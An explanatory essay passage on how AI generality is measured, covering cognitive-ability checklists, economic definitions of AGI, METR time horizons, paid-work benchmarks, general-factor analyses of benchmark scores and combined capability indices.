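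Conversely, machines have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues note that language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and they present their list of faculties as a starting point. They define each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. zxsimon accepts that people and models can look alike from the outside, but doubts that "cognitive abilities" is the right term for something that works so differently inside.

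The objection is serious if the theory is supposed to explain how a machine's abilities are organized, but much weaker if the theory only supplies a checklist. A system that can't recall yesterday's instructions has a real limitation, whether or not recall forms a single factor in machines. The checklist still lacks evidence about how much each item matters. For people, decades of research connect test scores with success at work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish such connections for AI.

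### Where decisions appear on the lists

Neither list has a heading for making good decisions. The closest items in *A Definition of AGI* are planning and adaptation, which together are worth 2 of the 100 points. Many of the other 98 points are for abilities that a good decision may require, such as knowledge and memory, but a system could earn them without choosing a course of action and dealing with its results.

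Decision-making is more prominent in the list by Burnell and colleagues. Its executive functions include setting goals, planning, suppressing habits and choosing between competing responses. Problem solving includes breaking a problem into smaller goals and carrying out a plan. Learning includes learning from rewards and punishments, and metacognition includes estimating one's chance of success.

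The traveller choosing between walking and the bus would use most of these faculties. Seeing the rain is perception, recalling that rain jams the road is memory, and estimating the chance of a jam at more than 40 percent takes reasoning and good calibration. Setting out on foot despite a habit of taking the bus requires inhibitory control. The traveller must also decide how much risk to accept. Burnell and colleagues treat willingness to take risks as a propensity, something a system tends to do, and leave it out of the ten faculties. A decision rule such as maximin would presumably count as a propensity too. Leaving out decision rules makes sense if no rule is more intelligent than the others, but then two systems with identical profiles could make different choices from the same information.

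Good scores on the separate faculties also don't guarantee good decisions. Some models that Li and colleagues tested could identify the facts and apply them separately, but struggled to do both at once. The composite faculties are meant to reveal failures like this, so they may be the most informative part of the profile for measuring decision-making strength.

Conversely, a system with poor memory might make excellent decisions for months by keeping careful notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the notes as a contortion that hides a defect. Judged by decision-making strength, the system deserves full credit for as long as the notes work, just as a forgetful manager with a good diary does. The profile would still be useful, because the system's owner could use it to predict what would happen if the notes were lost.

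## What do tests of paid work and long tasks show about generality?

AI systems can do useful work in many occupations, and the length of software task they can handle is growing very fast. But their success varies greatly from one kind of work to another, and the tests mostly cover work that someone else has already defined. Testing the work directly at least avoids the need to predict how well a system will do it from a cognitive profile.

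### Defining AGI by the work it can do

The economic definition counts a system as AGI if it can do most of the work that people do for pay. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an early version, the "employment test", in 2005, and the AGI Society includes it in its list of tests for general intelligence. Under this test, a machine with human-level intelligence could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most such work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

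For several years, large sums depended on what counted as AGI. Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's license covered only technology developed before OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that happened. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI.

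None of this applies anymore. The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive license through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The economic definition has an advantage over tests based on puzzles and games because people care about the results of paid work. Most jobs also require several abilities, so one strong ability isn't enough to do them. And the economy supplies many tasks that AI researchers didn't invent.

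The disadvantage of measuring economic value is that it depends on much more than ability. The $100 billion threshold is an extreme case, because a narrow system for placing advertisements might reach it, while a generally intelligent system that its owners gave away would earn nothing. If the law lets only doctors prescribe drugs, a system that prescribes better than any doctor still can't do the job, and a new law could change that without any improvement in the system. People may prefer humans for their own sake, as when they pay to watch chess grandmasters who would lose to a program on a phone. The word "most" is also unclear, since a system might be able to do most jobs but not the ones that pay most of the wages.

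In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks are already not worth the cost of a leading model. Their benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and finance. This focus is reasonable for tracking where the best models will be most useful, but it makes the benchmark less suitable for measuring generality.

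Most of these problems go away if the question is whether a system could do the work to an acceptable standard, regardless of what the law or the market allows. The main tests of paid work measure roughly this.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works.

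METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.

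The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success at different lengths:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × *d*))

Here *d* is the number of doublings that would bring the task's length up to the horizon, and *s* is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. A 2-hour task is two doublings short of the horizon, so *d* is 2 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80 percent. A 32-hour task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so *d* is −2 and the chance is about 20 percent.

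| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with current AI. In the example, raising the bar to 80 percent shortens the horizon to about 2 hours, and the 99 percent horizon would be about 5 minutes if the curve held that far. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

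An 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system can also be much more likely to succeed at some 8-hour tasks than at others, so it doesn't have an even chance at each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even within software, a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a particular system can do it.

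Finally, the task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For METR, a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The horizons of 2026

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

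METR needed the new tasks because too few of its old ones were long enough to measure the newest models reliably. It had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

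The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. That equals a little over four months of progress at the current rate, so it matters little overall. It would be more serious if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because that could distort the growth rate as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether this happened.

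Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress more impressive than early progress, but it also means that a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show ability improving at a constant rate.

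### Does progress in software carry over?

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can handle within a field, so a long horizon in software alone is not evidence of generality. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a system that handles day-long tasks in one field might handle only tasks of a few minutes in another.

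One likely reason is that models are easier to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, and cautioned that it may not extend to other tasks.

METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in software, METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when a program checks it.

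Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from the companies' published figures that OpenAI's models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

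Some of this gap comes from how the hours are measured. METR's testers are new to each task, while a company's own researchers know the code and may finish the same work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would leave at least a threefold difference at OpenAI and a fourfold one at Google. The comparison is rough because it combines different companies' data with an extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of an employee's work.

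### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other benchmarks take their tasks from a wider range of occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares three of them.

| | Tasks | Average human time | Who grades | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% |
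| APEX-Agents | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI, against a list of facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 4% |

For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and picked occupations in which people do much of the work digitally. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent, which together make up its 74 percent.

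OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, a successor with longer projects, for its own use. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain is evidence of continued improvement, but it doesn't show how close the model is to a professional's standard.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that freelancers completed for real clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000, in 23 fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which human evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

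The best automation rate was 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 it had risen to 15.8 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Companies have released several stronger models since, so the July figures probably understate what AI can do now.

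In February, AI matched or beat professionals on about 75% of one set of paid tasks and about 4% of another, the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attributed the low score partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. The July results count against length as an explanation. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that the models did no worse on the longer ones. The models could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

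This makes it harder to use time horizons to measure general intelligence. In software, longer tasks are usually harder for AI, so a time horizon is a useful summary. Across paid work as a whole, longer tasks apparently aren't harder, at least for the models of July, so no single number of hours describes what a system can do.

Grading the work is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, between two and three times the human evaluators' scores, though it still ranked the models correctly. For a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge can catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, so assessing the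 work takes some of the same skills as doing it.

The projects also show how much an economic definition can depend on prices. Clients had paid freelancers an average of about $600 per project, and the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. If it always spent the maximum and succeeded 15.8 percent of the time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not including the cost of checking which results were acceptable. If the model's price halved, that figure would fall to about $475, and Fable 5 would look cheaper than the freelancers though it would be no more capable than before.

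### Trying to replace employees

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results.

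These tasks all come from one small research organization, so we can learn little from them about other jobs. But they show that a model can be near the top of most benchmarks and still produce work an employer wouldn't accept. Work that scores 65 percent could need an hour of corrections, or it could be missing an essential part.

Nearly all of this work involves operating a computer, which some benchmarks test separately. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent and Fable 72.9 percent on OSWorld 2, a test of using desktop software. On AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business processes, Astra scored 41.4 percent and Fable 31.4 percent. Both models can evidently use ordinary software much of the time, but completing a business process with it is harder.

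### The rest of the job

Most tests of paid work give the system a problem that someone already knows is worth solving and can be solved. In GDPval, the account manager's task begins after the client has asked for a quote and someone has gathered the prices. A real account manager also decides which clients to pursue and how large a discount to risk, and may notice that the client has asked for the wrong equipment. Science News points out that people often have to find out what the problem is, decide what to do first and recognize when to give up. TasteVal is closer to this kind of work because the model chooses its own experiments, but the test still supplies the research problem.

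Many goals are still unclear after someone sets them. One brief in the Remote Labor Index asks for a 60-second animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company. A freelancer would probably show the client a draft and ask whether the tone was right, but the AI has to submit its work without asking. Brand and Burnham note that the same is true of all three benchmarks they compared. Being unable to ask for help makes the test harder than the job, although the test is also easier in one way, because the client never changes their mind.

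Brand and Burnham conclude that a very high score would mean people delegate more tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking, not that AI could replace them. These benchmarks can't establish more than that. But because they leave out planning, they also provide no evidence that AI is bad at it, and TasteVal's results suggest that AI is already very good at planning in some fields.

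Mistakes in the tests also have few consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites this and other differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and resources are rarely scarce. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. This goes too far, because a system that couldn't complete long, well-defined tasks would be unlikely to manage long, messy ones, and AI systems are quickly getting better at the well-defined kind. But Witkin is right that the missing features could change which tasks are worth giving to an AI.

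Suppose the system with an 8-hour horizon earns a company $500 for each task it completes, and each failure costs the company $3,000 because nobody notices it until a customer complains. On 1-hour tasks, with 89 percent success, the company gains about $115 per task on average. On 2-hour tasks, with 80 percent success, it loses $200. If failures cost nothing, it would gain $400 on each 2-hour task. Whether the company should delegate 2-hour tasks therefore depends on the cost of failure as well as the system's horizon. A system that could tell which tasks it was likely to fail could turn them down, and might then be worth using for 2-hour tasks even when each failure costs $3,000.

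## Do scores on many benchmarks reflect one general ability?

One number predicts most of a language model's benchmark scores, but this doesn't prove that the model has one general ability. Although models' results on paid work are uneven, those that do best on one benchmark tend to do best on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and still disagree about its cause.

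### How psychologists find a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Psychologists summarize these correlations with the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. They call it a general factor if every test has a positive weight and it captures far more variation than the next component.

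Suppose there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation, *r*. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

When five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, a single factor can explain 60 percent of the variance in their scores. With five unrelated tests, the figure is 20 percent, because each test contributes a fifth of the total variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores. Different sets of tests given to people also yield almost the same factor.

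None of this explains why the tests correlate. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical summary from a single mental capacity that might cause it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any such capacity. Suppose the mind has eleven unrelated skills, each test draws equally on six of them, and any two tests share three of those skills. Scores on any two tests would then correlate at 0.5. Five of these tests would produce a general factor that accounts for 60 percent of the variance in scores, even though no general ability exists in this example.

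### What the studies of AI models found

To apply this method to AI, researchers treat each model like a person taking the tests. A 2023 study led by Ryan Burnell covered 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), Burnell's study described the models' performance with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

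Later studies found a stronger general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for three-quarters. Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main tests. Those tests cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses only benchmarks created since 2023 and finds that the general factor accounts for a smaller share of the variation.

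| | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About 50% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. The first two studies used factor analysis, which counts only the variation that tests have in common, and Epoch AI estimated many missing scores. The choice of models also matters, because scores correlate highly almost automatically when the models range from weak old ones to strong new ones. But all four shares are far larger than unrelated tests would produce.

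In each study that checked, a general factor left some of the correlation between benchmarks unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* finds an extra link between a test of general knowledge and one of arithmetic, apparently because the knowledge test includes questions on science and mathematics. After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found that scores in competition mathematics and advanced science were still correlated (0.59), as were scores in arithmetic and programming (0.53). Most correlations between the two groups were negative. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialized abilities beneath the general one.

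The grouping is plausible, but the negative correlations are mostly an artifact. The five tests count almost equally toward the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. Under this constraint, even five sets of random noise would correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

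Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened, from 92 percent of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The 64 percent figure comes from four models and four tests. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually much more. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

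Epoch AI's second component is easier to interpret. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component is only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

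### Could separate abilities produce the same pattern?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything.

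Suppose a company has one team for mathematics and another for programming, and neither team's work helps the other. Its three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 percent in mathematics and 30, 55 and 80 percent in programming. The scores are perfectly correlated, even though the two abilities are unrelated.

Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing the effect of time. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores on each of the five tests. When Krakauer compared each model with the trend for its date, the general factor still explained 77 percent, down from 90, so the correlations don't come only from newer models being better. Model size could also contribute, because models released on the same day can differ greatly in size and cost, and a small, cheap model is usually worse than a large one at nearly everything. Krakauer adds that developers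 train on overlapping text from the internet and work to raise their scores on the same known benchmarks.

Epoch AI has also compared how benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. One would expect a small gap like this in the deep world. But some of these benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

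A test that developers hadn't prepared for would be more informative. The new C-test, in which models continue series generated by hidden rules, comes close. Hernández-Orallo found that models' ability on it had a rank correlation of 0.76 with Epoch AI's combined index, which uses entirely different tests. This is some evidence that ability carries over to unfamiliar problems. However, the twelve models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation more likely, and developers may well have trained them on other series.

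### What improves when a model trains on one kind of task

An experiment can distinguish between the two possibilities better than a correlation can. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing but no software engineering. The model first learned from another model's successful attempts, then practiced the tasks with a program grading its work. The researchers tested it before and after training on new tasks of the same kind and on five outside benchmarks.

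| | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

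Scores rose on every outside benchmark, including the two for software work, but by much less than on tasks like those in training. The largest outside gain, on Toolathlon, is the weakest evidence of transfer because that benchmark inspired the training tasks and shares some of their tools.

The model seems to have learned better working habits, such as checking its work, which can help with both spreadsheets and programs. After training, it ran a formal test of its code in 73 percent of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 38 percent, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task about an online store, the original model calculated conversion rates above 100 percent because it divided the wrong way round. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided correctly.

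This result supports a case between the two worlds, in which tasks share some abilities but not all. It comes from a single training run, and another run might have given different gains. None of the five benchmarks focuses on mathematics or vision, the areas where Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component suggests that training for agent work stops helping.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

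Whichever world is closer to the truth, the correlations make a combined index useful. Averaging raw scores is unfair when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only hard ones will look weak. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The predicted score is

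score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and *a* is 2 for both.

| | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
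|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model Q | 3 | 98% | 50% |

If model P takes both tests and model Q takes only the hard one, both average 50 percent, but the index correctly puts Q a full point ahead. It can do this only because other models have taken both tests, and their scores show that one is harder. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

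Suppose a third model scores 50 percent on both benchmarks. A capability of 1 would explain its score on the easy benchmark but predict 2 percent on the hard one. A capability of 3 would explain its score on the hard benchmark but predict 98 percent on the easy one. No single number fits this model, so it must have strengths that the scale doesn't represent.

The predictions fit real models fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions resemble the third model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

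Ho and colleagues say a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, but they assume one for simplicity. Because they assume it, the index's existence isn't evidence of one general ability. The good fit is some evidence, but the fit would be just as good if developers had improved many separate abilities together. The index is useful either way, because it accounted for 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

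Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score, and a highly specialized model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. In Epoch AI's table of records, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with an uncertainty range of roughly 159 to 165. GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken it by late July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and stronger models have come out since.

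### A weighted average instead

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Every model takes the same tests, and the firm combines the results with fixed weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists them for the current version:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
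| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A 20-point gain on FrontierCode raises a model's total by 3 points, while the same gain on AutomationBench raises it by 1. A third of the weight for AA-Omniscience rewards models for not guessing when they don't know the answer. Readers can see these choices and disagree with them. The ECI calculates each benchmark's influence statistically, but people still choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

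Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on its release.

A score of 65 can be compared only with scores from the same version of the index. The Decoder reported a score of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September, Artificial Analysis scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, which it said was 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, implying a score of 47 for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol had presumably not become worse, so the drop must come from changes to the tests or how the firm scored them. The ECI handles this better because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale, although existing scores shift a little with each recalculation.

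The two indices can also disagree about which model is best. In July, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 one point above Claude Fable 5, which was one point above GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI ranked the three in the opposite order. A general factor can separate a strong model from a weak one quite reliably, but when models are this close, their order depends on the choice of tests and weights.

### Measuring breadth separately from average ability

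Like any average, either index can hide how uneven a system is. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a separate measure of generality, based on how a system's success changes as tasks get harder. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, restate it as

generality = 1 ÷ spread

The spread is how widely a system's successes are scattered across difficulty levels. Suppose two systems attempt equal numbers of tasks at six levels.

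| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| System B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The spread is the square root of a sum. Each difficulty level adds to the sum its squared distance from the average difficulty of the system's successes, multiplied by the success rate at that level. System A's successes have an average difficulty of 2, so its spread is √(1 + 0 + 1), or about 1.41, and its generality is about 0.71. System B's successes have an average difficulty of 3.5. Its spread is about 2.96 and its generality is about 0.34, less than half of A's.

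This matches one sense of "general". System A can do any task up to a certain difficulty, whatever the subject. System B fails half of even the easiest tasks, perhaps because it has mastered half of the subjects and knows nothing about the rest.

But the measure is useful only for comparing systems with the same average. A system that succeeded at every task on all six levels would have a spread of about 4.18 and a generality of 0.24, below both A and B, although it does at least as well as both on every task. A system that could do only the easiest tasks would have zero spread, so its generality would be infinite. The measure therefore has to be used alongside a measure of ability. It also needs a single scale of difficulty for very different tasks. The C-test measures difficulty in bits, but only for tasks that involve continuing a series.

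### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A task can be hard because it requires obscure knowledge or because it requires a long chain of reasoning. Unlike a single difficulty scale, ability-demand scales distinguish these. Evaluators rate how much of each ability a task requires, then describe a system by the level of demand it can usually meet on each scale.

Suppose system X can handle demands up to level 5 in reasoning but only level 1 in knowledge, while system Y can handle up to level 3 in both. Both average level 3. Only Y can handle a task that demands level 2 reasoning and level 3 knowledge, and only X can handle one that demands level 4 reasoning and level 1 knowledge. An index with one number per system would predict the same winner on both tasks, or a tie.

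The ADeLe Team, which develops ability-demand scales, objects to average scores because using them means assuming that a system will face the same mix of tasks in use as in the test. That was reasonable when each system had one job, but people now give language models a constantly changing mix of tasks. With ability-demand scales, an evaluator can rate the abilities a new task demands and predict whether a system will manage it. The predictions depend on choosing the right abilities and rating the tasks well, which is also the difficulty with applying human cognitive profiles to machines.

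### Should tests measure generality instead of intelligence?

Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. They keep the first, that a system should handle many tasks, and drop the other two: that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success.

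Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton represent the rest, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every sport, and doesn't find it. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without making the other two assumptions, but not that those assumptions are false, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the three sports make incompatible demands.

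They also present evidence that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests don't necessarily do better in LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to rely on one puzzle test. It is weaker evidence against a general factor, because researchers derive that factor from many tests, and because votes may reflect an answer's style as well as its quality.

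Their own definition of generality also changes. They first define it as average performance over a range of tasks, then argue that an average can't distinguish systems like A and B and switch to the measure based on spread. The first definition is close to Legg and Hutter's score and depends just as much on the choice of tasks and weights.

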